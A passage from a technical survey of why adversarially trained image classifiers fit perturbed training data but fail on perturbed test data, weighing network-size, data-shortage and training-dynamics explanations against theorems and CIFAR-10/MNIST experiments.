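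A small network can nevertheless classify the checkerboard robustly. It rounds each of the first d − 1 coordinates to the nearest grid position, which undoes any perturbation with radius δ < ε. It then adds the position numbers and applies a zigzag function that equals +1 at even sums and −1 at odd ones. For four positions per coordinate and d = 3,072, rounding takes about 55,000 parameters and the zigzag about 28,000. Smoothness is therefore not necessary for a small robust classifier, because a rule with abrupt changes can also need few parameters if it consists of a few simple steps.

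## Whether the shortage is of parameters or of data

Even when a small robust network exists, a learner has to find it from N labelled examples. According to a rival explanation, the robust generalization gap comes from too few examples rather than too few parameters. The main evidence is a proof by Schmidt and colleagues that robust classification can require far more data than clean classification, even when a linear classifier is robust.

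### Two Gaussian classes

In their model, an input with label y = ±1 equals yθ* plus independent normal noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The vector θ* has length √d, so its entries are typically about 1 in size, and σ is of order d^(1/4). The noise hides the signal in any single coordinate, but summing over all d coordinates recovers it.

Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 6 and every entry of θ* is +1 or −1. A learner with a single example (x, y) can use w = yx as the weights of a linear classifier. On a fresh input, y times the classifier's output averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 3,650, so the clean test error is about 0.3%. An attacker with ℓ∞ radius δ can lower this value by δ‖w‖₁, and ‖w‖₁ is about 48,500, mostly because of the noise in the training example. With δ = 1/4, the average falls to about −2,100 and the robust test error is about 72%. If the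 learner instead averages yᵢxᵢ over five examples, the noise in w shrinks and the robust test error drops to about 0.6%.

In general, one example is enough for 1% clean test error, while 1% robust test error takes at most order δ²√d examples (for δ between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4). Schmidt and colleagues also prove that every learner needs at least order δ²√d/log d examples when θ* is drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. In the proof, z is the best estimate of θ* from N examples, and the attacker replaces each fresh input x by x − yz. The two classes then have exactly the same distribution from the learner's point of view, so every classifier is wrong half the time on average. The attack is allowed if no entry of z exceeds δ. These entries have standard deviation √(N/(σ² + N)), and the largest of d such entries is about √(2 log d) times as big. Setting that largest entry equal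 to δ and solving for N gives the bound.

The classifier with weights θ* is robust and has only d parameters, so the shortage in this model is entirely of data. However, the lower bound on the number of examples grows with the dimension, and at d = 3,072 and δ = 1/4 it is still less than one.

The additional examples need not have labels. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) state in *Robust Alignment* that on the order of √d unlabelled inputs can close the gap in this model. A classifier trained on the labelled data first labels these inputs, and the learner then averages over them.

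The amount of data required also depends on which classifiers the learner may use. A second model from Schmidt and colleagues resembles Nakkiran's rounding example, except that the learner must learn which sign each coordinate tends to have in each class. Linear classifiers again need √d times as many examples for robustness as for standard accuracy, up to logarithmic factors. But for any δ < 1, a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to −1 or +1 needs only one example.

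### Linear classes with a margin

Gaussian classes overlap, so they do not satisfy the separation assumption behind the size bounds. *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2020) studies classes for which some linear classifier has zero robust test error. Let κ be the diameter of the data divided by the largest margin a hyperplane can achieve, both in the ℓ2 norm. The paper proves that, for every κ above 20, every learner has expected robust test error of at least order d/N on some such distribution. The hyperplane with the largest margin has expected clean test error of at most order κ²/N on the same data.

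In the hard distributions, the balls of attack radius δ around the two classes almost touch, so only one hyperplane is robust, although any hyperplane between the classes is enough for clean accuracy. A learner can find the robust hyperplane only from examples near the edge of each class, and the number of these examples it needs grows with d.

The dependence on d disappears if a hyperplane separates the δ-balls around the classes with a positive margin. For this case, Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a variant of the perceptron, a classical algorithm for linear classifiers. For each training example, it finds the worst perturbed input z and adds yz to the weights if the current classifier gets z wrong. The expected robust test error is at most of order κ_δ²/N, where κ_δ is the diameter of the enlarged classes divided by the remaining margin.

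All these robust classifiers have d + 1 parameters, so data is again the only obstacle. The gap is modest at CIFAR-10's dimension, d = 3,072. Since κ must exceed 20, the ratio of d/N to κ²/N is below 8, ignoring constant factors.

### Unseen cells of the grid

Both shortages occur at once on the grid data behind the exponential size bound. There, φ labels the G = K^(d−1) grid points, and the attacker can erase the clue in the last coordinate. Suppose φ is random and the learner has seen N examples drawn uniformly from the grid.

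If a fresh input lies at a grid point that did not occur in training, its label is a fair coin toss that is independent of everything the learner has seen. Once the attacker has erased the clue, the classifier must predict the coin toss from the grid position alone. It fails with probability 1/2. A fresh input is at an unseen grid point with probability (1 − 1/G)^N on average, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}^{\delta}_{\mathcal{D}}(f)\big]\;\ge\;\frac12\Big(1-\frac1G\Big)^{N}\;\ge\;\frac12\Big(1-\frac{N}{K^{d-1}}\Big).$$

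This bound does not depend on the number of parameters. With two grid positions per coordinate and d = 31, G is about 1.07 billion, and training on 50,000 examples leaves an expected robust test error of at least 49.99%. Reducing it to 10% takes at least 1.7 billion examples. The same 10% requires about 18 million parameters, using the count for 32-bit weights in the section on the exponential bound. A network of that size is easy to build, so the data requirement is harder to meet at this dimension.

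Unlabelled data would not help much here. The clean classifier x_d − 1/2 labels every unperturbed grid input correctly, so an unlabelled input is as informative as a labelled one. The learner still needs exponentially many inputs, whether or not they are labelled.

For the hard labelings, more data without more parameters does not help either, because the size bound of Li and colleagues holds for any number of training examples. In that bound, the same φ is hard for all small networks. The data bound averages over φ, so it shows that every learner has a hard labeling, but which labeling is hard may depend on the learner.

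### Data on which size alone is the obstacle

If φ is fixed and known, a learner needs no examples, but the size bound still applies, so needing many parameters is logically distinct from needing much data. A single known distribution is a trivial case, however, because any learner could have the answer built in. A fairer test is a family of labelings that each require a huge network, but where a few examples are enough to identify the right labeling.

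A counting argument shows that such families exist. Nearly all labelings of the grid are hard for small networks, so we can choose 2^d hard ones and give the learner the list. The learner picks any labeling on the list that agrees with its examples. A labeling that is wrong on more than 10% of the grid agrees with N random examples with probability at most 0.9^N, so the examples rule out all such labelings with at least 99% probability once 2^d · 0.9^N is at most 0.01. With two positions per coordinate, this takes about 250 examples at d = 31 and 450 at d = 61. Over the same increase in d, the number of 32-bit parameters needed for 10% robust test error rises from about 18 million to about 2 × 10^16.

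| | A small robust network exists | Every robust network is exponentially large |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples are enough | Linear classes with room beyond δ | Grid, φ from a short list of hard labelings |
| Robustness takes many more examples than clean accuracy | Gaussian classes; linear classes without room beyond δ | Grid, random φ |

The published size bounds prove that hard labelings for such a list exist, but do not construct any. We can define a hard labeling φ in words, for instance as the first in alphabetical order that no 32-bit network below the threshold matches on 90% of the grid, but finding it would mean checking every such network.

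If a program computes φ from the grid position in T steps, a ReLU network with a number of parameters polynomial in T can round the perturbed coordinates and then simulate the program. So if the required network size is exponential, no efficient program can compute the labels from the perturbed inputs. That would be strange for photographs, which people label at a glance. A polynomial requirement doesn't imply this, and it could still exceed the size of the networks in use.

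### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derive a polynomial requirement of this kind. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant Lip(f), the largest change in the output per unit of ℓ2 distance between inputs. The labels lie in [−1, 1] and contain noise, so even the best prediction has a mean squared error ν² > 0. For a class of functions with p parameters, the following holds with high probability for every f in the class:

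$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f(x_i)-y_i)^2\le\nu^2-\eta\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Lip}(f)\ge\tilde\Omega\Big(\frac{\eta}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{Nd}{p}}\Big).$$

The condition on the left means that f fits the training data better than the noise should allow, so it has memorized some of the noise. If the number of parameters p is of order N, the Lipschitz constant must be of order √d. Keeping it bounded as d grows requires about Nd parameters.

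The theorem assumes that the parameters have polynomial size and that small changes to them change f only slightly. It also assumes isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant is almost constant over nearly all inputs. Uniform distributions on high-dimensional spheres and suitably scaled Gaussians have this property.

The core of the proof uses random ±1 labels and one fixed function f with Lipschitz constant L. By isoperimetry, f cannot be near +1 on a substantial share of inputs and near −1 on another, and the rarer value has probability at most about exp(−d/L²). If both labels are common in the training set, f fits all N points with probability at most about exp(−Nd/L²). A class with p parameters behaves like a finite set of about exp(p) functions, up to logarithms in the exponent. The class can therefore contain a function that fits the data only if p is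 at least of order Nd/L².

This lower bound is much larger than the √(Nd) for robust memorization because the restrictions on the parameters prevent a network from storing many labels in one weight. The bound is nearly tight, because Bubeck and Sellke store the N training points and their labels in N(d + 1) numbers and add a smooth bump for each point, which gives a Lipschitz constant of O(1).

For CIFAR-10 and a WideResNet-34-10, √(Nd/p) is only about 1.8, and the constants weaken the bound further. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives a proof with explicit but unoptimized constants, in which the leading factor is η/512. This makes the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant less than 0.004η.

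Bubeck and Sellke themselves compare the law with image data, in a discussion that they call highly speculative. For ImageNet, a set of 14 million photographs by their count, they guess that robust models need 10^10 to 10^11 parameters, compared with 10^8 to 10^9 in the robustly trained networks of the time. The guess depends on the effective dimension of the images, which they take to be about a hundredth of the number of pixels. They also cite Pope and colleagues' estimate of about 40, which would reduce Nd to 560 million, within the range of the existing networks. (They do warn that data on a small manifold can behave as if its dimension were larger.)

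Training time matters under the law, unlike under the exponential size bound, because the law applies only once training error falls below the noise level. A network of fixed size can therefore remain smooth until it starts to memorize noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training before that point and regard Rice and colleagues' results on early stopping as confirmation.

Nd parameters are not sufficient, however. According to Peter, other researchers have shown that random-features models remain non-robust at every size in their setting. He also reports a 2026 counterpart for classification, in which the average distance to the decision boundary is at most of order p/(N√d), where p is now the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the class. Keeping this distance constant requires p of order N√d instead of Nd.

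### From smooth fitting to robust test error

The law relates training error to the Lipschitz constant, and neither determines robust test error. A classifier that jumps from −1 to +1 halfway between two separated classes has an infinite Lipschitz constant but zero robust test error. Bubeck and Sellke's bumps are smooth and fit every training point, but their sum is 0 at almost every new input on a high-dimensional sphere. Bubeck and Sellke call the question of how the three quantities are related "a fantastic open problem".

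More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take up this problem for squared loss. If f has Lipschitz constant L, an attacker with ℓ2 radius δ can change its output by at most Lδ. The robust training loss is therefore at most (√R + Lδ)², where R is the clean training loss. No function can have a test loss below ν², with or without an attack. If R is at most ν² − η, the gap between robust test loss and robust training loss is thus at least

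$$\nu^2-\big(\sqrt{\nu^2-\eta}+L\delta\big)^2 .$$

For ν² = 0.25 and η = 0.16, the guaranteed gap is 0.16 at Lδ = 0 and 0.09 at Lδ = 0.1, and no gap is guaranteed at Lδ = 0.2. The guaranteed gap is largest when there is no attack because it comes from ordinary overfitting to noisy labels. The same argument implies a gap between clean training loss and clean test loss, so it does not explain why a network would generalize well on clean data but poorly under attack.

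More and colleagues compare this gap with an upper bound based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random signs. They conclude that, over the whole class of functions with Lipschitz constant L, L must be at least of order N^(1/d). *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) had already obtained this rate for smooth fitting without the isoperimetry assumption. N^(1/d) is 1.004 for CIFAR-10, so the bound hardly grows with the data.

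The second result covers only functions with small robust test loss, and its bound on L depends on δ. For fixed δ > 0, the bound approaches (ν − √(ν² − η))/δ as N grows, instead of increasing without limit. The result also requires η to exceed 2C_d N^(−1/d) plus smaller terms, where C_d is an unspecified constant that depends on the dimension d. Even if C_d were 1, N would have to be greater than (2/η)^d, which is more than 2^d because η is below 1.

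The number of parameters appears in neither result. More and colleagues point out that it would appear only under further assumptions, such as isoperimetry. Their theorems therefore relate smoothness to the robust generalization gap but do not show that a larger network would reduce the gap. Like the original law, they also require noisy labels, so they do not apply to the grid data, whose labels are noiseless.

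## From the size gap to what training finds

The size bounds describe which classifiers exist, but the robust generalization gap concerns the one classifier that gradient descent reaches. Li and Li connect the two through three claims:

1. Adversarial training reaches low robust training error.
2. Some CGRO classifier has moderate size.
3. Every classifier that is robust on unseen data is exponentially large.

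Li and Li say only that the high complexity of robust classifiers "may lead" adversarial training to end at a CGRO classifier, and they add that it is unclear how training gets there.

### What the inference needs

Low robust training error does not imply low clean test error, as the sum of bumps from the section on robust memorization shows. The known bound on the size of that sum is no larger than the bound for the patched classifier. Size therefore does not explain why training would end at a CGRO classifier rather than a useless memorizer, so the argument has to take clean accuracy as an observation.

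With that observation, the conclusion no longer depends on the existence of a small CGRO classifier (Theorem 4.4). If a trained network has low clean test error and low robust training error, and no network of its size is robust, then it is a CGRO classifier by definition. Theorem 4.4 only explains how a network of moderate size can have both low errors.

The inference depends mostly on the claim that robust classifiers are too large. This claim must hold for the actual data and network, but the exponential bounds prove it only for some labelings. If it holds, more data, a better algorithm or early stopping cannot make the network robust.

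Where it fails, the same network can represent both robust classifiers and CGRO classifiers, and both kinds can fit the training set perfectly. In the one-dimensional example from the opening section, the two differ only in the position of one switch. To explain why training ends at a CGRO classifier in such a case, we also need a claim about which solution training selects.

### Features that are easy to fit

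Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025) come closest to making such a claim in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*. They argue that if perturbations make a data set much harder to fit, a network that minimizes the training loss will rely on simple features and ignore more complex robust ones.

Their theorem concerns two-layer networks with all weights between −1 and 1, inputs in the cube [0, 1]^d and classes some positive distance apart. The margin of a network f on an example (x, y) is yf(x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. Suppose that the following two conditions hold for some width W₀, with probability at least 1 − p over the draw of N training points:

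- Some network of width W₀ has a margin of at least c₀ on every training point.
- We can add one perturbed copy of each training point, at most δ away, such that no network of width W₀ has an average margin above c₁ on the originals and copies together.

Now take any width W > W₀ and any network of that width that minimizes the ordinary logistic loss on the N original points. With probability 1 − O(p), its robust test error is at least of order

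$$\frac{c_0-2c_1}{dLW_0}-\frac{c_1}{dLW_0}\Big(\frac{W_0}{W}+\frac1{W_0}\Big)-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(d/p)}{N}},$$

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the activation function (1 for ReLU).

A short calculation for width W₀ itself shows where the first term comes from. Since some network has a margin of c₀ everywhere, the minimizer's average loss is at most log(1 + e^(−c₀)). The logistic loss is convex, so the minimizer's average margin on the original points is at least c₀. Its average margin over originals and copies is at most c₁, so its average on the copies alone is at most 2c₁ − c₀. If c₀ > 2c₁, this is negative, so the network misclassifies some copies. With ReLU units, no output exceeds (d + 1)W₀ + 1 in absolute value, so the misclassified share of copies is at least (c₀ − 2c₁)/((d + 1)W₀ + 1).

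Yu and colleagues cite the grid data behind the exponential bound as a case where a small radius is enough. In the example with four grid points, an attacker can lower the last coordinate of a positive input from 0.55 to 0.45, the value for negative inputs. A network that uses only this coordinate, such as x₃ − 1/2, has a positive margin on the original input and a negative margin of the same size on the altered copy, so its average margin is zero however large its weights are.

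The bound is informative only if c₀ is very large. For d = 3,072, W₀ = 1,000, N = 50,000 and p = 0.01, the square root is about 0.016. Even if c₁ is zero and all other constants are 1, c₀ must exceed about 49,000 for the bound to be positive.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only ordinary training. In the calculation above, the misclassified copies are perturbed *training* points, so the network has positive robust training error. This fits the results of ordinary training, but adversarial training penalizes these errors and can remove nearly all of them. The theorem compares fitting the clean training points with fitting the perturbed ones. To explain a CGRO classifier, we would have to compare two ways of fitting the perturbed points, one that also works on unseen inputs and one that does not.

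Yu and colleagues also prove that a network can be large enough to represent an accurate classifier but too small for training to find it. For some distributions, some network of a certain width reaches at least 99% clean accuracy. But once N is at least of order d² log d, with high probability every network of that width that minimizes the training loss has at most 60% accuracy. The data contain outliers, which a narrow network can fit only by losing accuracy elsewhere. Much wider networks avoid the problem. If something similar holds for robust accuracy, a larger network could reduce the gap even when a smaller robust network exists.

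### A small robust classifier that adversarial training misses

Li and Li's second model shows that a CGRO outcome does not always reflect a shortage of parameters. They divide each input into P patches of n numbers, so d = Pn. One patch contains the signal αyw\*, where w\* is a fixed unit vector, α is the signal's length and y = ±1 is the label. The other patches contain Gaussian noise orthogonal to w\*. The attacker may change only the signal patch, and only along w\*, by at most δ.

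The network applies m filters w₁, …, w_m to every patch. In the case that Li and Li's proof treats, its output is, up to a constant factor,

$$f(X)=\sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{P}\langle w_r,X[j]\rangle^3,$$

where X[j] is the j-th patch.

A single filter is enough for robustness. If w₁ = w\* and all other filters are zero, the noise patches contribute nothing because they are orthogonal to w\*. If the attacker changes the signal to (αy + t)w\*, with |t| ≤ δ, the output is (αy + t)³. This has the same sign as y whenever δ < α, so the robust test error is zero with only n nonzero weights. Every network in this family with at least one filter can represent this classifier.

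Adversarial training nevertheless ends at a CGRO classifier. Theorem 5.9 of Li and Li assumes that

- the number of filters is of order N,
- the signal is much longer than the noise in a patch,
- the attack radius is δ = α(1 − 1/(√n polylog n)), just below α, and
- gradient descent with small steps minimizes a weighted sum of clean and adversarial logistic loss, starting from small random weights.

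After polynomially many steps, with high probability, clean test error and robust training error are both o(1), but robust test error is at least 1/2 − o(1).

The theorem also describes what the network has learned. Let U be the sum of ⟨w_r, w\*⟩³ over all filters, and let V be y times the total output from the noise patches. An unperturbed input has margin α³U + V, and the strongest attack reduces this to (α − δ)³U + V. After training, α³U is of constant order, and so is V for every training point. This leads to four cases:

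| Input | Signal term | Noise term V | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training point, clean | Positive, constant order | Positive, constant order | Correct |
| Training point, attacked | Almost zero | Positive, constant order | Correct |
| Fresh input, clean | Positive, constant order | Small, random sign | Almost always correct |
| Fresh input, attacked | Almost zero | Small, random sign | Wrong about half the time |

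The attack shrinks the signal in the training examples but leaves the noise intact. As a result, once the network has learned enough of the signal to classify clean inputs, memorizing the noise lowers the adversarial loss faster than learning more of the signal does. The network is large enough to represent the robust filter, so its size is not the cause of its failure.

### How close the attack must come to the signal

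The result depends on a radius very close to α. For n = 10,000, if we ignore the logarithmic factor, δ is 0.99α and the attack leaves one millionth of the signal term. The noise in a fresh input has a typical correlation of only 1/√n, or 0.01, with the noise that the network has memorized, and the cube of this is also about one millionth. The logarithmic factor in δ makes the remaining signal slightly smaller than the noise term, so the noise term determines the prediction. An attack of radius α/2 would leave one eighth of the signal term, and the same trained network would withstand it on almost all fresh inputs.

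The patch model shows that training can miss a small robust classifier under the paper's restricted attack, but it doesn't show this for a general ℓ2 attack. Li and Li state that the classes are more than 2δ apart because δ < α. This is true if the signal is always in the same patch, since inputs of opposite classes then differ by at least 2α. But if the signal's position varies, inputs of opposite classes with signals in different patches are only about √2α apart in the ℓ2 norm, because the noise is much shorter than the signal. An attacker who could change every patch could move both inputs to their midpoint, about 0.71α from each, and no classifier of any size would be robust on both.

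### The simulation with δ = α

Li and Li also trained such a network, with ten filters, on 20 synthetic examples, each made of two patches of 100 numbers. It reached 100% robust training accuracy and 98.5% clean test accuracy, but only 17.5% robust test accuracy.

However, they set both α and δ to 10, whereas the theorem requires δ < α. At δ = α, the attacker can erase the signal, leaving only noise that is independent of the label. Whatever a classifier predicts from this noise is wrong for one of the two equally likely labels, so no classifier can have more than 50% robust test accuracy. The simulation therefore cannot show that training failed to find a robust classifier, because none exists at δ = α. At δ = 9.9, the single filter w\* would reach 100% robust test accuracy.

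The 17.5% figure is also too low for the attack in the theorem. The trained network classifies clean inputs well, so its output rises with the signal, and the strongest restricted attack at δ = α reduces the signal to zero. The prediction then depends only on the noise and is right half the time on average. Li and Li measured robust accuracy with "the standard PGD attack", which probably changed the noise patch too.

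### When adversarial training does generalize

At smaller radii, adversarial training can find a robust classifier even if some training labels are wrong. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Arora, 2024) studies inputs of the form x = yμ + ξ, where μ is a fixed vector and ξ is random noise, and a small share β of the labels is wrong. "Benign overfitting" means a network fits even the wrong labels but still predicts nearly as well as possible on new data.

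They train two-layer networks on worst-case perturbed inputs, and the attacker may use any ℓ2 perturbation of length δ. For ReLU networks, a width of order log N is enough. After enough steps, robust training error is zero with high probability, and clean test error is close to β. For δ up to ‖μ‖²√(N/d)/C, the robust test error satisfies

$$\mathcal{L}^{\delta}_{\mathcal{D}}(f)\le\beta+2\exp\Big(-c\Big(\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{C}\sqrt{\frac Nd}-\delta\Big)^2\Big).$$

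Here C is a constant and c depends on the noise distribution. If each label is wrong independently with probability β, no classifier can have a robust test error below β, so the trained network is nearly optimal when the exponential term is small. In the proof, adversarial training at these radii follows almost the same path as ordinary training.

The guarantee on clean test error holds for δ up to ‖μ‖, but the guarantee on robust test error covers a much smaller range. Because the theorem assumes d ≥ C‖μ‖²N, that range extends to at most ‖μ‖/C^(3/2). In the patch model, δ is almost as large as the signal, so the two theorems are compatible. Wang and colleagues leave attacks of moderate strength as an open problem. Their theorem also requires d to be at least of order N². For CIFAR-10's training set, N² is 2.5 billion, while the actual dimension is 3,072.

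Their experiments show how the CGRO pattern can appear in this model. They trained networks of width 1,000 on 100 examples, with 10% wrong labels and δ = 0.1‖μ‖, and reached 100% robust training accuracy. As they raised the dimension d, robust test accuracy began to drop when d was of order ‖μ‖², while clean test accuracy stayed high until d was of order ‖μ‖⁴. Between these two dimensions, the network fits the perturbed training data and does well on clean test data but poorly on perturbed test data.

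A linear classifier with weights μ is robust throughout this range. For ‖μ‖ = 5 and standard Gaussian noise, a typical input is five standard deviations from the decision boundary, and the attack moves it only half a standard deviation closer. Excluding inputs with wrong labels, the classifier fails on about three in a million under attack. The trained network doesn't find this classifier because 100 examples don't determine the direction of μ precisely enough in high dimension. The problem is therefore too little data, as in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues.

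Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, had reported benign overfitting for adversarially trained linear classifiers. Wang and colleagues question this claim because the paper does not show that the trained classifier has low robust training error.

When a linear classifier is adversarially trained with logistic loss and an ℓ∞ attack, gradient descent turns the weights towards the direction that leaves the largest margin after the attack. Earlier work had proved this only for step sizes that shrink exponentially with √d. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) extends the analysis to larger steps and gives a faster rate of convergence. No comparable result is available for the deep networks used on CIFAR-10.

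### Ordinary training and robust networks of moderate size

Ordinary training can also fail to find a small robust network, even with unlimited width. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) consider data in k clusters, where all points in a cluster share a label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal.

Suppose the centres are exactly orthogonal, and ignore the noise within clusters. One simple classifier adds up the centres, each multiplied by its label, and uses the sum as the weights of a linear function. It labels every cluster correctly, but a perturbation of length √(d/k) in the direction of the weights is enough to bring any centre to the decision boundary. A network with one ReLU unit per cluster does much better. Let μⱼ be the centre of cluster j and yⱼ its label, and take

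$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}y_j\,\sigma\big(\langle\mu_j,x\rangle-d/2\big).$$

At a cluster centre, only that cluster's unit is active, and an attacker needs a perturbation of length √d/2 to switch it off. Activating units of the other class takes an even longer perturbation. For d = 10,000 and k = 100, the linear classifier fails at distance 10, while the network, which has about a million parameters, fails at distance 50.

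Frei and colleagues prove that robust networks also exist when the clusters are noisy. At every width of at least k, some two-layer ReLU network withstands perturbations of length √d/8 on almost all inputs. Ordinary training does not find such a network when there are many clusters. They prove this for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on at least k ln² d examples. If both labels have a constant share of the clusters and the training loss falls below 1/N, the weights converge in direction to a network that classifies new clean inputs well but fails under perturbations whose length is of order √(d/k).

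This holds at every width, so adding parameters does not help. The harmful perturbation points in the same direction for nearly all inputs, apart from its sign, and works against every network that gradient flow might converge to. Adversarial training would encounter this perturbation on the training points and penalize it, so the theorem does not show that adversarial training would also fail to find the robust network.

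Other features of training can change the outcome even when the number of parameters stays the same. Min and Vidal proved that gradient flow finds robust solutions on clustered data if the network uses a polynomial version of the ReLU activation, according to *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026). Hao and Zhang (2024) prove in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* that, in overparameterized linear regression, the solution with the smallest norm is vulnerable in the benign-overfitting setting even when the true function is robust. They obtain similar results for two-layer networks whose weights stay close to their initial values.

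Even when training moves towards a robust solution, it may take too long to get there. Smorodinsky and colleagues study a network with two ReLU units and two training points, −1 and +1, with opposite labels. The most robust decision boundary is at 0, and gradient descent converges to it, but for almost every initialization the learned boundary's distance from 0 after t steps is of order 1/ln t. If the distance were exactly proportional to 1/ln t and equal to 0.1 after a thousand steps, reaching 0.05 would take a million steps and reaching 0.025 would take a trillion.

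## Experiments on network size, memorization and robust test accuracy

In the patch model, a robust network small enough to build exists, but training does not find it. Experiments can test whether the same happens on photographs or whether the networks used there are too small to be robust. Experimenters can change network size, training time, labels and data separately to see which ones affect robust test accuracy.

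### What the size account predicts

For a given architecture, let E be the lowest robust test error that any setting of its weights θ achieves:

$$E=\min_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}^{\delta}_{\mathcal{D}}(f_\theta).$$

Network size is the limiting factor if a trained network's robust test error is close to E, the lowest robust test error that any training of the same architecture could reach. If the error is well above E, the network is large enough and the problem lies in the data or the training. Nobody can compute E for a real network, but the robust test error of any trained network is an upper bound on E for its architecture.

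The size account leads to four predictions:

- As networks grow, they should first become accurate on clean images, then fit the perturbed training images, and become robust on unseen images only at much larger sizes.
- A trained network should be correct throughout the δ-ball around training images, but often not around test images.
- Networks of ordinary size should be able to fit perturbed images with arbitrary labels.
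- At a fixed size, a different training time, different training targets or more data should hardly reduce robust test error.

The predictions about δ-balls and arbitrary labels require only that robust memorization take few parameters, so they would hold even if a robust network were small. Only the prediction about fixed size distinguishes the network-size explanation from competing ones.

None of the experiments below can test whether the network size needed grows exponentially with image dimension, because all CIFAR-10 images have the same dimension. A direct test would have to measure the network size needed at several image resolutions.

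### Wider networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Li and Li (2023) trained a 34-layer WideResNet at four widths on CIFAR-10, using PGD training for 200 epochs at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. Their paper, *Towards Understanding Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, is another version of their 2025 paper. The width factor multiplies the number of channels in each layer, so the number of parameters grows roughly with its square. The parameter counts in the table are sums over the layers, and the last column gives the robust generalization gap.

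| Width factor | Parameters | Clean test accuracy | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 million | 82.56% | 64.19% | 43.39% | 20.80 points |
| 2 | 1.9 million | 84.92% | 79.82% | 43.74% | 36.08 points |
| 5 | 11.6 million | 85.83% | 97.37% | 46.25% | 51.12 points |
| 10 | 46.2 million | 86.05% | 99.57% | 50.08% | 49.49 points |

The order matches the prediction. The smallest network is already fairly accurate on clean images but cannot fit a third of the perturbed training images. At width 5, the network fits nearly all of them, but its robust test accuracy is still below 50%.

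Between widths 1 and 5, robust training accuracy rises by 33 points and robust test accuracy by only 3, so the gap between them grows with network size over this range. The smallest network has the smallest gap because it does poorly on both sets. Network size can therefore explain a high robust test error, but this error becomes a large gap only once the network is big enough to memorize the training images.

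Li and Li report that the gap gradually narrows as the network becomes larger still. On CIFAR-10, the only evidence for this is the step from width 5 to width 10, which narrows the gap by 1.6 points. Robust training accuracy could rise by at most 2.6 points after width 5, so any larger gain in robust test accuracy was bound to narrow the gap. The 3.8-point gain in robust test accuracy is more informative. It comes after the network has almost finished fitting the training set, so extra parameters are useful for something besides memorization.

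This gain is equally consistent with the idea that small networks cannot represent a robust classifier and the idea that wide networks are easier to train, since a narrow network may be able to represent a good classifier that training does not find. The gain counts against a close analogy with the hardest grid labelings, on which small networks can hardly do better than guessing. The networks in the table resist attacks on almost half of the unseen images, and the share rises with size.

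On MNIST, Li and Li enlarged a small convolutional network (LeNet) by factors of 4, 8, 12 and 16 and adversarially trained it at ℓ∞ radius 0.3. At the three smallest sizes, adversarial training produced a network that gave every image the same label, with a robust training accuracy of 11.7%, although ordinary training at the small sizes produced a classifier that was accurate on clean images. Robust training accuracy exceeded 99% at the two largest sizes.

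Li and Li take this as agreement with their theorems, and it shows that fitting perturbed images takes a larger network than fitting clean ones. But the jump from 11.7% to 99% looks more like a failure of optimization than a gradual shortage of parameters. A network that can classify clean digits can surely resist attacks on more than 11.7% of its training images, even if it has to ignore the hardest ones. The attack is also severe. Yang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.737 between classes on MNIST, so two balls of radius 0.3, one around an image from each class, cover 81% of that distance. The corresponding figure for CIFAR-10 is 29%.

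### Width and depth in earlier experiments

Rice and colleagues varied the width of a 28-layer WideResNet in 2020. For each width, they recorded the lowest robust test error during training and the average over the last five epochs. Doubling the width factor from 10 to 20, which increases the network from 36 to 146 million parameters, reduced the lowest error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final error from 51.4% to 48.8%. Over the whole range of widths, the final error followed a double-descent curve, falling, rising and then falling again, while the lowest error kept falling as the networks grew.

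The shape of a network also matters. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, compared a 28-layer network of width 20 with a 46-layer network of width 15. Both have about 146 million parameters and take about the same time to train. The deeper network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.96 points higher, or 0.66 points higher with additional training data. Rearranging the same number of parameters achieved more than half of what Rice and colleagues gained by quadrupling them. The size bounds count parameters without regard to shape, so they cannot explain this difference.

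### The loss around training and test images

If adversarial training ends near the patched classifier, which overrides a clean classifier inside the training balls, the loss should be low inside these balls and may rise sharply at their edges. Li and Li checked this by measuring the largest increase in loss within a radius r of each training image,

$$\max_{\|\xi\|_\infty\le r}\big[L(f(x+\xi),y)-L(f(x),y)\big],$$

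and the largest gradient of the loss within the same radius. They averaged both over the training images and repeated the measurement for different r. The networks were a LeNet trained on MNIST for 20 epochs at radius 0.1 and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 for 15 epochs at radius 8/255. On both data sets the loss was flat up to the training radius and steep beyond it.

Adversarial training optimizes for flatness inside the radius, so that flatness is expected. The steep rise outside is more interesting, because the distance-based classifier f* from the opening section would behave differently. On CIFAR-10, f* keeps the correct label up to half the distance between the classes, which is about 27/255, more than three times the training radius. The trained network therefore does not resemble f*. It could still be robust on unseen images, because a network that is robust everywhere up to exactly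 8/255 could show the same steep rise just beyond that radius.

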